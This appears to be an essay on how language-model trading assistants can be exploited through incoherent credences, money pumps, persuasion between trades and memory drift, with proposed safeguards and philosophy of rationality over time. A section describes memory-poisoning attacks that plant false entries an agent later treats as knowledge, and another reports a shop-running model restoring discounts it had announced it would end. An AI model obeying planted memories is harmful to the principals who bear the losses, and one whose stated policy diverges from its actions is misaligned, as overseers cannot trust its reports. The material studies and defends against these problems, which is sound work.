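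The theory assumes that the decision maker knows the full structure of the problem, but language models often lack this information. A session prompted with "accept or wait?" may have no information about how often its operator will run the same prompt or what the next offer will be. The operator is more likely to know, and can calculate the policy and put it in the instructions.

### When the outcome determines how many sessions run

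In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga made famous in 2000, researchers put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after the first waking they erase her memory of it. Philosophers disagree about what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. Halfers answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she expected to wake either way. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions about a third of her wakings follow heads.

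The same situation arises whenever software restarts a task. Suppose the brackets are equally likely to arrive on time or late, and a late delivery causes a time-out that makes the software rerun the same prompt. The assistant then has one session if the brackets are on time and two if they are late. In each session, it gets the same text and may buy a ticket that pays 1 euro if the brackets arrive on time.

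If each session pays *x* for the ticket, the manufacturer gains 1 − *x* when the brackets are on time and loses 2*x* when they are late. The gain and loss are equal at *x* = 1/3, so the manufacturer breaks even at a price of 33 cents, although the chance of on-time delivery is 50%. If the firm honoured only one purchase per run, the break-even price would be 50 cents.

The price at which a session will buy depends on both its credence and its decision theory. A causal reasoner considers only the ticket on offer and pays up to its credence. An evidential reasoner expects the other session to buy too if there is one, so it counts a double loss for late delivery. This gives four combinations:

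| Credence in on-time delivery | Causal decision theory | Evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 33 cents, safe | 20 cents, sure loss |
| 1/2 | 50 cents, sure loss | 33 cents, safe |

The bookmaker can exploit the two unsafe combinations by adding a bet before anyone knows the outcome, when all parties agree on a credence of 1/2. If the sessions pay 50 cents, the manufacturer gains 50 cents if delivery is on time and loses 1 euro if it is late. The bookmaker also sells the manufacturer one and a half tickets on late delivery in advance, for a total of 75 cents. The manufacturer then loses 25 cents whether delivery is on time or late.

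If the sessions value an on-time ticket at only 20 cents, they will pay 80 cents for a late ticket. The manufacturer then loses 80 cents if the brackets are on time and gains 40 cents if they are late. If it has also bought 1.2 on-time tickets in advance for a total of 60 cents, it loses 20 cents either way.

Christopher Hitchcock used a Dutch book of the first kind in *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) to argue for a credence of 1/3. Briggs replied in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that the argument depends on the decision theory, since an evidential reasoner with a credence of 1/2 bets at the same odds and also avoids a sure loss. An observer who sees the assistant pay 33 cents therefore can't tell whether its credence is 1/3 or 1/2. Inferring beliefs from choices requires knowing how many copies are choosing and whether each takes the others into account.

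In 2015, Conitzer constructed a variant of the problem in which the wakings differ in some detail but are otherwise symmetrical. He argued that evidential reasoners are certain to lose money in it, whatever their credence. His argument assumes that a choice in one situation is evidence about the choice in a slightly different-looking one. This is plausible for two sessions with the same weights whose prompts differ only in a reference number.

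### The best rule for a very small memory

A store that must condense its history into one of a few possible notes lies between the earlier sessions that remembered something and those that remembered nothing. Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover worked out the limits of such a memory in *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970). In their problem, one of two claims is true, and the system receives an endless series of independent reports. After each report, it may keep only one of *m* possible notes.

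Suppose that on-time and late delivery are equally likely at first. Let γ be the likelihood ratio of the report that most favours on-time delivery divided by that of the report that most favours late delivery. The lowest long-run rate of error that any rule can approach is then

1 / (1 + γ^((*m* − 1)/2))

The freight agents' reports from the previous section had ratios of 3 and 1/3, so γ is 9. With two notes the lowest error rate is 25%, which is no better than believing the latest report. With three notes it is 10%, and with four it is 3.6%. A system with unlimited memory could get its error rate arbitrarily close to zero.

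With three notes ("late", "unsure" and "on time"), the obvious rule moves the note one step toward "on time" after a good report and one step toward "late" after a bad one. Over a long series, the note will be wrong 7.7% of the time and "unsure" 23% of the time. If the system guesses whenever it is unsure, its error rate is 19%. The error rate falls to about 11% if a system with the note "on time" ignores nine out of ten bad reports, chosen at random, and one with the note "late" ignores nine out of ten good ones. It approaches 10% as the ignored share approaches 100%.

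This looks like confirmation bias, since the rule discards most of the evidence that contradicts the current note. The rule also makes the result depend on the order of the reports. If a system starts at "unsure", a good report followed by a bad one will probably leave it at "on time", while the reverse order will probably leave it at "late".

The bias is in what the system stores and need not affect its answers. Under the stubborn rule, the note "on time" supports a credence of 0.90. A session that reads this note and a bad report should answer 0.75, as conditionalization requires, but it has no note for 0.75. The odds at 0.75 are 3 to 1, a factor of three away from both the 9 to 1 of "on time" and the 1 to 1 of "unsure", so storing either note loses some information.

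If reports vary in strength, Hellman and Cover's best rules change the note only after the strongest reports on either side. A system with a very small store therefore does better to ignore many weak hints than to let each one change the note. A system that could keep a running total would waste information by ignoring them.

*Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (Andrea Wilson, 2014) extends the analysis to a decision maker who may have to act after any report. Wilson treats each memory state in each period as a separate player in a game of imperfect recall. This setup closely resembles a series of sessions that pass on short notes. The best rule again produces sticky beliefs and confirmation bias. It can also produce polarization, where the same evidence moves two people's beliefs further apart.

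These results only partly excuse updating errors in language models. A store that records its credence in a single claim to two decimal places has about a hundred possible notes, enough to make the unavoidable error in the freight example negligible. The limit matters more when a store must cover thousands of subjects and it is unclear which will come up again. The rules also assume that the truth stays the same. If the supplier's situation can change, a note that is hard to revise can stay wrong long after the change. Limited memory is an even weaker excuse for the entrenchment that He and colleagues measured, which occurred within a single chain of reasoning, while the earlier steps were still in the context.

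## How a counterparty can profit from a model over time

Errors of memory and updating may cost the manufacturer little if nobody exploits them. A counterparty can profit from them repeatedly in four ways. It can open many sessions and use only the best quote, provided the manufacturer honours quotes from any session. It can lead the assistant through a cycle of trades that exploits its inconsistent preferences, provided the assistant keeps trading. If it can add text to the context, it can shift the assistant's belief between two trades. It can also benefit from a false or misleading note in the memory store, and may not need to be present when the loss occurs.

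### Asking again for a better price

Suppose the assistant's price for a ticket on delivery varies from session to session, and every price between 50 and 70 cents is equally likely. A counterparty asks *n* fresh sessions for a price. On average, the highest and lowest quotes are

highest = 0.50 + 0.20 × *n* / (*n* + 1)

lowest = 0.50 + 0.20 × 1 / (*n* + 1)

With five sessions, the highest and lowest quotes average 0.667 and 0.533. The counterparty buys a ticket from the session with the lowest price, sells it to the session with the highest, and makes 13.3 cents on average, whether or not the brackets arrive. This is a sure loss for the manufacturer, since the highest quote can't be below the lowest. More sessions bring the profit closer to 20 cents but never above it.

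A counterparty that only wants to sell gets 66.7 cents for a ticket that may be worth 60. The manufacturer is then no longer certain to lose, because it gains 33.3 cents if the brackets arrive. But it still loses on average, even if the assistant's prices are right on average, because the counterparty sells only in sessions where the price is too high.

These figures assume that every quote stays open. If each new quote cancels the previous one, the counterparty can't go back to the best of the five, but it can stop as soon as it gets a good one. Its best plan is to accept the first quote if it is above 64.8 cents and to lower this threshold gradually, reaching 60 cents by the fourth quote. It then gets 65.5 cents on average, so cancelling old quotes hardly helps the manufacturer. It would help more if the manufacturer's software asked five sessions and quoted their average, because the highest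 of five such quotes would be about 63 cents.

The 20-cent range is an assumption. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, GPT-OSS-120B rarely changed its answer when asked the same question in the same words, so a counterparty would have had to reword the question to gain much.

### Trading in a circle

A money pump can work even when there is no uncertainty about the delivery. Suppose the assistant prefers aluminium brackets to steel, brass to aluminium, and steel to brass, and would pay 1 euro for each swap to a metal it prefers. Starting with a steel batch, it pays the counterparty 1 euro to swap steel for aluminium, another to swap aluminium for brass, and a third to swap brass for steel. The manufacturer has its steel batch back but has lost 3 euros, and the counterparty can repeat the trades.

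Economists also look for money pumps in records of ordinary purchases. Let *p^t* be the prices in period *t* and *x^t* the goods someone bought in that period, and let σ match each period with a period whose goods the trader buys. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) defines the trader's profit as

Σ_t *p^t* · (*x^t* − *x^σ(t)*)

Suppose an assistant buys brackets for a manufacturer. In the first week, steel brackets cost 3 euros and aluminium ones 1 euro, and the assistant buys ten steel. In the second week the prices are swapped, and it buys ten aluminium. A trader could sell the assistant the steel brackets for 30 euros in the first week and buy ten aluminium ones for 10, then sell it the aluminium brackets for 30 euros in the second week and buy ten steel ones for 10. The trader would make 40 euros and end with the same stock, which is called a money pump. *Tractable Estimation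 of the Money Pump Index* (2026) works with scanner records of real purchases. A money pump in such records isn't proof of a mistake, because the buyer's needs may have changed. In this example, the manufacturer may have needed steel in the first week and aluminium in the second.

Inconsistent preferences don't always lead to a loss. *There are no coherence theorems* reserves "exploitation" for cases where the agent's loss is someone else's gain. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent that prefers anchovy pizza to mushroom when it has anchovy, and mushroom to anchovy when it has mushroom. The agent never swaps in either direction, so nobody can charge it for a cycle of trades, even though its preferences look contradictory. Most tests of language models make the model choose between two options and don't let it keep what it has. A cycle of preferences in such a test is therefore a warning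 sign, but it doesn't establish that the model would make the corresponding trades.

### How often models' preferences form cycles

Cycles seem to be less common in more capable models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models and reported that cycles were less common in the larger ones. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) found that ten versions of Llama 2 and 3 mostly had transitive preferences, and the only violations were in versions trained for chat. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers 20 models and reports a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the chance of a cycle for choices based on Quora questions.

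Part of this trend may come from position bias. A model that always picks the first option will prefer A to B when A is listed first, B to C when B is listed first, and C to A when C is listed first. These choices form a cycle even if the model has no view about any of the three. When *AI Revealed Preferences* excludes the models with a strong position bias, the Quora correlation weakens to −0.60. With the same exclusion, the correlation for tasks in another collection, GDPval, is −0.25, which could be due to chance. But a counterparty that writes the offers can choose the order of the options, so a cycle caused by position could cost the manufacturer as much as any other.

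Random choice can also produce cycles. If three options are equally good and a model decides each pair by a coin toss, its choices will form a cycle a quarter of the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered data from more than 20 studies of supposedly intransitive people and animals and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity was lacking. The same caution applies to models. The cause of a cycle matters less when a firm uses a model's verdicts to rank things, because any cycle distorts the ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that when models grade other models' answers, the ranking can depend on which model serves as the baseline.

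Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that a counterparty could use a money pump to extract wealth from the principal of a model with cyclic preferences. They tested for such cycles in the financial choices of 12 models that answer without reasoning first. Each question offered two portfolios, described by expected return and standard deviation, and the model replied with a single letter. If a model preferred A to B and B to C, the researchers checked whether it also preferred A to C. Four models always did, seven did at least 95% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Haiku did 85.7% of the time.

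Those results are reassuring about a model's underlying ranking, but the researchers asked each question in both orders and combined the answers, which cancels any position bias. When both options were the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models put over 95% of their probability on one of the two letters. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the principal gets the same portfolio either way, but it could matter if one portfolio carried a small fee. All the models preferred a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk. That result also comes from the combined answers, so a model might still choose the worse portfolio if it were in the favored position and the fee were small enough.

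Adding a third option can also affect the choice between two others. Buchanan and Foster added a portfolio that was clearly worse than both originals and measured how much the odds between those two changed. On their scale, where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. For a single comparison, 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15. A supplier with two products could use such a decoy to steer the assistant towards the more profitable one. The manufacturer might overpay, but it would not be led through a cycle of trades.

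A firm that runs several models has a further problem, because they can have different attitudes to risk. Buchanan and Foster describe a portfolio's value as

μ − β(σ² + μ²)

where μ is its expected return in percent, σ its standard deviation, and β the model's aversion to risk. Their estimates of β range from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. For a portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, the formula gives 6.9 for Qwen and −1.4 for Ministral. Qwen should therefore consider it about as good as a guaranteed gain of 7%, and Ministral should consider it slightly worse than a guaranteed loss of 1%. If both models traded for the manufacturer at these values, a counterparty could buy the portfolio from one and sell it to the other at a profit.

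### Consistent rankings with inconsistent prices

A model can rank its options consistently and still lose money through a cycle of trades. Suppose the assistant always prefers brass brackets to aluminium and aluminium to steel. It would pay 20 euros to swap steel for aluminium and another 20 to swap aluminium for brass, but would accept 30 euros to go from brass back to steel. A counterparty that makes all three trades with it gains 10 euros.

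Each answer about a swap states how much better one offer is than another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, give the general condition for these amounts to fit a single value for each offer: they must add up to zero around every closed loop of swaps. If they do, the researchers can start from any offer and find every other offer's value by adding the amounts along any path to it.

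The researchers tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The prompt described a traveller's or tenant's preferences. The researchers then asked either for the most this person would pay for an item or, given two items with prices, how much the second price would have to change for the person to be indifferent between them. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, always in a separate session, and the researchers averaged the answers.

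The two kinds of question led to values that differed by too much to attribute to chance in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2% to 13% of comparisons, the answers clearly favoured opposite offers. A counterparty can profit from these differences through a short cycle of trades. Suppose one session would pay 260 euros for room Y, another would give up Y for room X plus 30 euros, and a third would sell X for 200 euros. After all three trades, the manufacturer has no room and has lost 30 euros.

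Comparisons between a direct swap and two smaller swaps failed less regularly, in 6% of cases for Qwen 3.6 27B and up to 69% for Claude Opus 4.8. Qwen's lower rate doesn't show that it was more consistent, because a test can detect a small inconsistency more easily when a model's answers vary little, and Qwen's values for hotel rooms had the largest errors of all. In an additional test with four paths, every model made larger errors when a change took 8 or 16 steps than when it took two. A counterparty might therefore profit more from many small swaps than from one large one.

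Even with the best possible value for every item, the remaining error averaged 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments and 19% to 45% for hotels. Part of this error is chance variation that averaging 15 answers doesn't remove. The method also assumes that the value of an offer equals the value of the item minus its price, which may not be true for someone with a tight budget. No one traded at the stated values. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that people's stated values are inconsistent too, but they did not ask people the same questions.

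Training can reduce some of these problems. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced REPAIR, a technique that refines and extends the training data. It made models' preferences more logically consistent while keeping them in line with human preferences. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices matched the target closely. Training two models that work for the same firm to the same target could remove the gap in risk aversion between them.

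A firm can also leave the model unchanged and trade at fixed prices, one per item, chosen to best fit the model's answers. If the assistant swaps items for the difference between their prices, the differences add up to zero over any series of swaps that ends with the starting item. This makes the money pump impossible, although the prices may still be wrong.

### Changing the belief between two trades

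Suppose a counterparty buys a ticket that pays out if the brackets arrive, paying the assistant 60 cents for it. The counterparty then argues persuasively that the supplier is reliable and sells the ticket back for 70 cents, making 10 cents whether or not the brackets arrive. The assistant is certain to lose if the counterparty can rely on the argument to work. In that case, the assistant's credence changes in a predictable direction, as in the Dutch book against an incoherent updating rule.

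A similar trade can succeed against an assistant that updates perfectly. If only the counterparty knows that a dispatch notice is coming, it can buy at 60 cents, show the assistant the notice, and sell at 80. The assistant is right to update on the notice. The counterparty profits because it had better information, and it couldn't have profited this way if the supplier had sent no notice.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen et al., 2025) measures how far conversation and reading move a model's answers. Each model answered a question, completed a task, and answered the same question again with the whole exchange still in its context. In the debate task, two models argued opposite sides for ten rounds about 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests with safety implications. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's mind with a set technique,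 such as providing information or appealing to empathy.

The reading and research tasks used 51 survey questions about politics and 14 topics concerning political and historical figures and their writings. In one task, the model read up to 80,000 words. In the other, it searched for material itself and wrote a report. The table gives the percentage of stated answers that changed:

| Model | Debate | Persuasion with information | Reading | Research |
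|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 10.8 |

Some of these changes could be noise. A model that answers "support" 80% of the time, whatever is in its context, will give different answers 32% of the time when asked the same question twice (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). The right comparison would be a control group of sessions that simply answered each question twice, but the paper's main text describes none. Without one, Grok 4's 27.2% is hard to interpret, and so are the smaller figures for research.

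GPT-5's figures are more convincing. If a model gives one of two possible answers with probability *p*, random variation alone changes its answer with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 0.5. The 54.7% after debate is only just above this limit, but the 72.7% after persuasion is far above it. Random variation also wouldn't explain Geng and colleagues' finding that reading moved the models' answers towards the politics of the text.

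To test whether the models were responding to relevant information, the researchers blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest in meaning to each question. In this smaller test, Grok 4 still changed 83% to 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts. That is too often to be chance, and it suggests that the general tone of a text can change a model's answers without any evidence about the question. DeepSeek also changed its answers about as often with the sentences blanked out as without, but its rates were mostly 7% to 20%, which chance could produce.

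After a debate, GPT-5 changed its action in 40.6% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 40.0%, although Claude had changed only 24.9% of its stated answers. Stated answers changed mostly in the first few rounds of persuasion, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A supplier that wants an assistant to change its order may therefore gain by continuing the conversation even after the assistant's stated opinion has settled.

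The results may not carry over to trading. Moral dilemmas have no agreed answer, and the two models disagreed on the safety requests from the start, so these topics left more room for persuasion than most facts about a delivery would. Research had a smaller effect than reading, probably because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. Newer models have replaced the ones in the table, and these figures can't show whether the new ones are harder to persuade.

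### Preferences that leak into other tasks

A counterparty can profit from a misleading note in a model's memory even if the counterparty didn't write it. Suppose a buyer planning a holiday tells the assistant that she always takes the cheapest option, and the assistant saves this as a note. Months later, the assistant orders brackets for her and picks the cheapest inspection because of the note, although she never said anything about inspections. The supplier can then deliver worse brackets.

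*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of mistake in tool calls. A tool call is an instruction from a model to other software, with settings such as a price tier or a level of checking. The researchers built 105 scenarios in which a user's private habit had no bearing on a professional task. In one, a user who skims novels asks the assistant to merge a large product catalogue, and the assistant selects quick validation instead of a thorough check.

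One study tested models with no stored memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a habit such as impatience or thrift. It measured the share of important settings that were worse with memories than without them. Across eight models, this share was 38% to 83% with the habit in memory and 5% to 12% with neutral memories. Settings still worsened when Mem0 and two other memory systems decided what to store and retrieve. These systems often dropped the personal context, so "cheapest option on holiday" could become a general instruction to save money.

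These are worst-case figures, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to produce as much drift as possible. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as a memory about "economy" travel and a tool setting called "economy". When the researchers gave each scenario the memories from another scenario about the same habit, 85% of the excess drift remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% for GPT-5.4.

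The same error can occur with real tools. An automated scan flagged 608 of 6,062 publicly listed tools as susceptible. The researchers tested 50 of the flagged tools and produced drift in 42, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged tools. Neither extra instructions nor filters for irrelevant memories fully solved the problem. The buyer loses here because the assistant has misread what she wants, but no set of trades guarantees anyone a profit.

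### False notes in memory

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false entry in the store through material that the assistant reads during normal work. In later sessions, the assistant treats the entry as its own knowledge. One false entry can affect many transactions. If it leads the assistant to accept a 2% surcharge on 50 orders of 1,000 euros each, the manufacturer loses 1,000 euros in total.

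Studies from 2026 found that such attacks often work. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested two agent systems and found an average attack success rate of about 50%. Agents that wrote and retrieved memories more readily were easier to attack. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) traced false memories from storage to their effect on a later conversation. When a separate program managed the memory, the attacker got the intended behaviour in 41% to 74% of the tests of conversational behaviour.

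The models in that study differed greatly in how often they stored planted memories. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored a false memory in only 15 of 200 attempts to influence later actions. The choice of model is therefore a safeguard, at least against attacks like these.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, over series of up to 60 tasks. It excluded the session in which the false information arrived, so any effect it counted had to come through memory. All five systems were vulnerable, though some resisted better than others, and tailoring the attack to a particular system increased the attack's success by about 2% to 31%.

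Defences have had mixed results. Dash and colleagues found that existing protections against malicious instructions cover memory poisoning only partly, because a false entry can look like an ordinary fact. Some methods that Pulipaka and colleagues tried reduced false entries, but not reliably across models or against attackers who adapted. Singh's tests showed that limiting how much a low-trust source can change a belief also limits true corrections from such sources.

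All three studies counted changes in what the assistant stored or did, which doesn't show how much money an attacker would make. A loss from a false note also differs from a Dutch book, because an assistant with perfectly coherent credences would lose too if it had good reason to trust its memory. The attacker commits fraud, and the remedy is to check where the note came from.

### A shop that brought back its discounts

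Anthropic's report on Project Vend (2025) describes how a version of Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Customers, most of them employees, talked Claude into giving discounts. After one customer questioned the policy, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it reportedly offered them again within days.

The episode resembles persuasion more than a money pump. A customer who gets a discount keeps the item, so the shop doesn't end up with its original goods and less money, as it would in a money pump. The customers got lower prices by asking for them, without needing to change any belief about an uncertain event.

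The discounts may have returned because later sessions didn't have the new policy in their context, or because the model had it and granted the next request anyway. Better memory would have helped only in the first case, while checkout software that refused discount codes would have worked in both.

### What price rules, spending limits and ledgers prevent

The manufacturer can limit its losses without making the assistant more coherent. With a fixed price list, the assistant can discuss an offer, but other software sets the price. A spending limit caps what the assistant can lose in a given period. A shared ledger records every quote, trade and holding, and software checks the ledger before a session can commit the manufacturer to anything.

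| Source of loss | Kind of loss | Fixed price list | Spending limit | Shared ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests for a quote | Sure if the counterparty both buys and sells | Prevents it | Caps it | Prevents it if the first quote stands |
| Circular trades | Sure | Prevents it | Caps it | Blocks the trade that completes the circle |
| Persuasion between trades | Sure only if the shift is reliable and the assistant trades before and after it | Prevents it while the list stays the same | Caps it | Shows that the same party bought low and sold high |
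| Drift from personal memories | Plain error | Protects prices but not other settings | Caps spending but not poor quality | Little effect |
| Planted memories | Fraud | Protects prices but not the choice of supplier | Caps it | Exposes false claims about past trades |

Spending limits have to apply to the whole firm. If the limit is 50 euros per session, a counterparty can open 40 sessions and reach 2,000. A limit also doesn't remove the cause of the loss, so a counterparty can come back every day and take the full amount. Because the software can't distinguish bad trades from good ones, a low limit will also block some purchases that the manufacturer needs.

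The ledger could include a rule against any trade that would return the manufacturer to an earlier holding with less money. In the bracket example, this blocks the swap from brass back to steel. The rule stops the counterparty from repeating the cycle, but it doesn't undo the first two trades, so the manufacturer has paid 2 euros and is left with brass, although the assistant would still rather have the original steel. A ledger also protects against planted memories only if the model can't edit it. If the model writes entries in its own words during sessions, an attacker can corrupt the ledger like any other note.

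A fixed price list gives the strongest protection but can go out of date. If the list still prices a delivery ticket at 60 cents after a dispatch notice has raised its value to 80, anyone who has seen the notice can buy tickets and expect to make 20 cents on each. The manufacturer has to update the list, but if it uses the assistant's latest answer, a counterparty can again change the prices by persuading the assistant. The manufacturer can reduce this risk by suspending trade when a notice arrives and changing prices only after software or an employee has confirmed the notice with the supplier.

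## Which coherence requirements apply to which system

A fixed price list protects the manufacturer however incoherent its assistant is. But no firm can list a price for every judgement it wants from a model, so it still has to decide which of the model's answers should be consistent with each other. That depends partly on whether the same believer holds them. On Monday the assistant gave delivery by Friday a credence of 0.60, and on Tuesday it gave failure to deliver by then a credence of 0.50. Because these credences sum to more than 1, they contradict each other if one believer holds both, but are only a disagreement if two believers hold one each.

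### Models, instances and threads

In 2025 the philosopher David Chalmers asked what people are talking to when they talk to a language model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out his answer and the objections to it. Chalmers looks for something that processes the inputs and produces the outputs, persists through a conversation, appears to have coherent beliefs and desires, actually has those beliefs and desires, and forms a single system.

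The model itself, meaning the mathematical function that the weights define, fits the criteria on this list poorly. It is an abstract object that need not run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for one set of beliefs to describe it. A physical instance, meaning a particular machine running the model, does change. But a provider may send successive turns of one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, and each server may handle many conversations at once.

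A virtual instance is the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of hardware. Some services switch models partway through, for example from a standard model to a reasoning model, so the conversation contains two virtual instances. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a sequence of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. The believer then lasts as long as the conversation, but it is spread over several machines and sometimes several models.

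Jonathan Birch rejects all of these candidates. In his view, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which is too little to sustain a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also stores vectors for every token it processes and uses them at later steps. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. They take this as a reason to prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

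The reply may matter for questions about minds, but it makes little difference to coherence, because the weights and the text fully determine these vectors.

Chalmers's threads run through one conversation, while a memory store links separate conversations much more loosely. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) call an item active only if it can affect the model's next output, so storage alone doesn't make it active. An agent's name can be active at one step, its role at the next and its safety constraint at a third, without all three ever being active together. Similarly, one session may retrieve the storm warning and another the dispatch notice. The thread as a whole has then received all the evidence, but no single run of the model has had all of it at once.

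Beckmann and Butlin accept that no single answer may be clearly correct, but a theory of coherence doesn't need one, because its requirements can apply to different systems. A requirement on a single set of answers can apply to one run with its context. A requirement on how answers to different evidence relate can apply to the model, and a requirement on what carries over between runs can apply to the thread. The principal bears the losses in every case, rather than the run, the model or the thread.

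### Hedden's case for time-slice rationality

In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), Brian Hedden argues that it doesn't matter whether conflicting credences belong to one person or two. In his example, a physicist named Frank favours a different interpretation of quantum mechanics at breakfast, mid-morning, lunch and tea, without getting any new evidence. At a conference in Frankfurt, different physicists defend the same range of views. Frank seems irrational and the conference doesn't, which suggests that people need to agree with their past selves but not with other people. Hedden instead attributes the difference to evidence. Frank's evidence stays the same, while the physicists at the conference presumably have different evidence. If they shared all their evidence, they would have to agree too.

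Hedden defends two theses. What you ought to believe at a time doesn't directly depend on your attitudes at other times, and your beliefs about your own past and future attitudes have the same role as your beliefs about other people's. His main argument runs as follows:

1. A machine scans a woman called Pre, destroys her body, and builds exact duplicates, Lefty and Righty, in two other cities. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as either.
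2. Anyone who knows what evidence Lefty has can work out what Lefty ought to believe, without settling that dispute.
3. Conditionalization ties Lefty's credences to Pre's only if Lefty is Pre.
4. Conditionalization therefore makes Lefty's rational beliefs depend on a fact that has no bearing on them, so it can't be a basic requirement.

This case is routine for a language model, because software creates a Lefty and a Righty whenever it copies a conversation into two branches. Baldelli and colleagues did this in their Hangman games.

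Someone could replace identity with psychological continuity, which both duplicates have with Pre. Hedden objects that continuity comes in degrees, and nobody has a formula for being partly bound by earlier credences. He also asks why continuity should matter to belief at all, since it usually isn't evidence about the question at hand.

His other argument starts from internalism, the view that being rational means believing sensibly given your own perspective:

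1. Your perspective at a time consists of your mental state at that time.
2. Your past credences are not part of that state, except through whatever traces they have left in it.
3. What you ought to believe now therefore doesn't depend directly on your past credences.

A stateless session fits these premises better than a person does, because Monday's answer leaves no trace in it. Sarah Moss reaches a similar conclusion about conditionalization, the standard updating rule. In a passage that Jennifer Carr quotes in *Don't Stop Believing* (2015), Moss calls it naive to read the rule literally, as linking earlier credences to later ones, and proposes to read it as a rule for a single time.

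The diachronic Dutch book is the main argument on the other side, and Hedden compares it to a prisoner's dilemma. In the dispatch notice example, suppose the bookmaker adds a small premium to every trade. Monday's session and Wednesday's session then each do better by their own credences if they accept, whatever the other does. By those same credences, each would do better still if the other refused, but both accept and the manufacturer loses. Hedden doesn't think two prisoners are irrational just because they end up with a result they both wanted to avoid, and he sees no reason to call the sessions irrational either. Unlike the prisoners, who don't care about each other, the sessions work for the same firm, but Hedden replies that the loss comes from their different opinions about how to serve that shared interest.

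### Discarded evidence and bad reasoning

Carr thinks Hedden's view permits too much. She describes a man with strong opinions about whether capital punishment deters crime. He reads a study that counts against his view, involuntarily loses every trace of it, and stays as confident as before. His beliefs never conflict with the evidence he has at the time, yet discarding evidence is a standard example of irrationality. Carr also imagines someone whose beliefs are coherent at every instant but change completely every minute. When asked where she comes from, this person says Orlando, then Paris, then Guelph.

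A stateless assistant can't help losing what it learned in earlier sessions. Carr doesn't accept inability as an excuse, since someone who can't stop believing contradictions is still irrational. She compares rational requirements to traffic laws. A driver who gets a speeding ticket has already broken the law but must still pay the ticket, and an agent that can't be coherent over time should still be coherent at each time. Carr also cites Wolfgang Schwarz's point that anyone who built a robot to gather information would program it to keep what it found. This is a good reason to give an assistant a memory, but it doesn't show that an assistant without one reasons badly within a session.

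Another of her arguments bears directly on apparent beliefs. Many philosophers hold that having a belief means being disposed to act in a certain way. On this view, whatever gives someone a credence of 0.6 in a claim also gives them a credence of 0.4 in its negation, so nobody can be incoherent in one context at one moment. People are incoherent only when they act on different beliefs in different contexts. If so, someone who accepts only requirements that apply at a single moment has no substantive requirements left.

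A language model's single answer of "60%" can't contradict itself, and the experiments on incoherence all needed at least two answers. But software can copy one context into several branches and add a different question to each, so a model can still be incoherent within a single context.

*A Reply to the Synchronist* (Podgorski, 2016) accepts Hedden's premises but denies that they rule out requirements that apply over time. Podgorski thinks Hedden makes the same mistake as Zeno, who argued that a flying arrow never moves because it isn't moving at any single instant. In Podgorski's view, Hedden shows at most that the beliefs you ought to have at each instant depend only on that instant. Other requirements may apply to stretches of time, like a policeman's order not to move, which nobody can violate at an instant. Podgorski proposes that these requirements govern processes such as reasoning.

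Hlobil (2015), in *There Are Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, gives the example of someone who believes not-A, "if B, then A" and "if not-B, then not-A", and then infers not-B. The inference is valid if it relies on the first two beliefs and fallacious if it relies on the first and third. The person's beliefs before and after are the same either way, but only the fallacious inference breaks a rule, so the rule must apply to the inference and not to the beliefs before or after it.

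Language models write out steps of this kind, and Hedden's arguments give no reason to excuse a bad one. The process view also applies differently to the three ways of setting up the assistant. Within a context, each step of reasoning causes later ones, so the whole chain is open to criticism. In a memory-augmented thread, the process includes writing and retrieving notes. No process connects two stateless sessions, because nothing in Monday's session affects Tuesday's.

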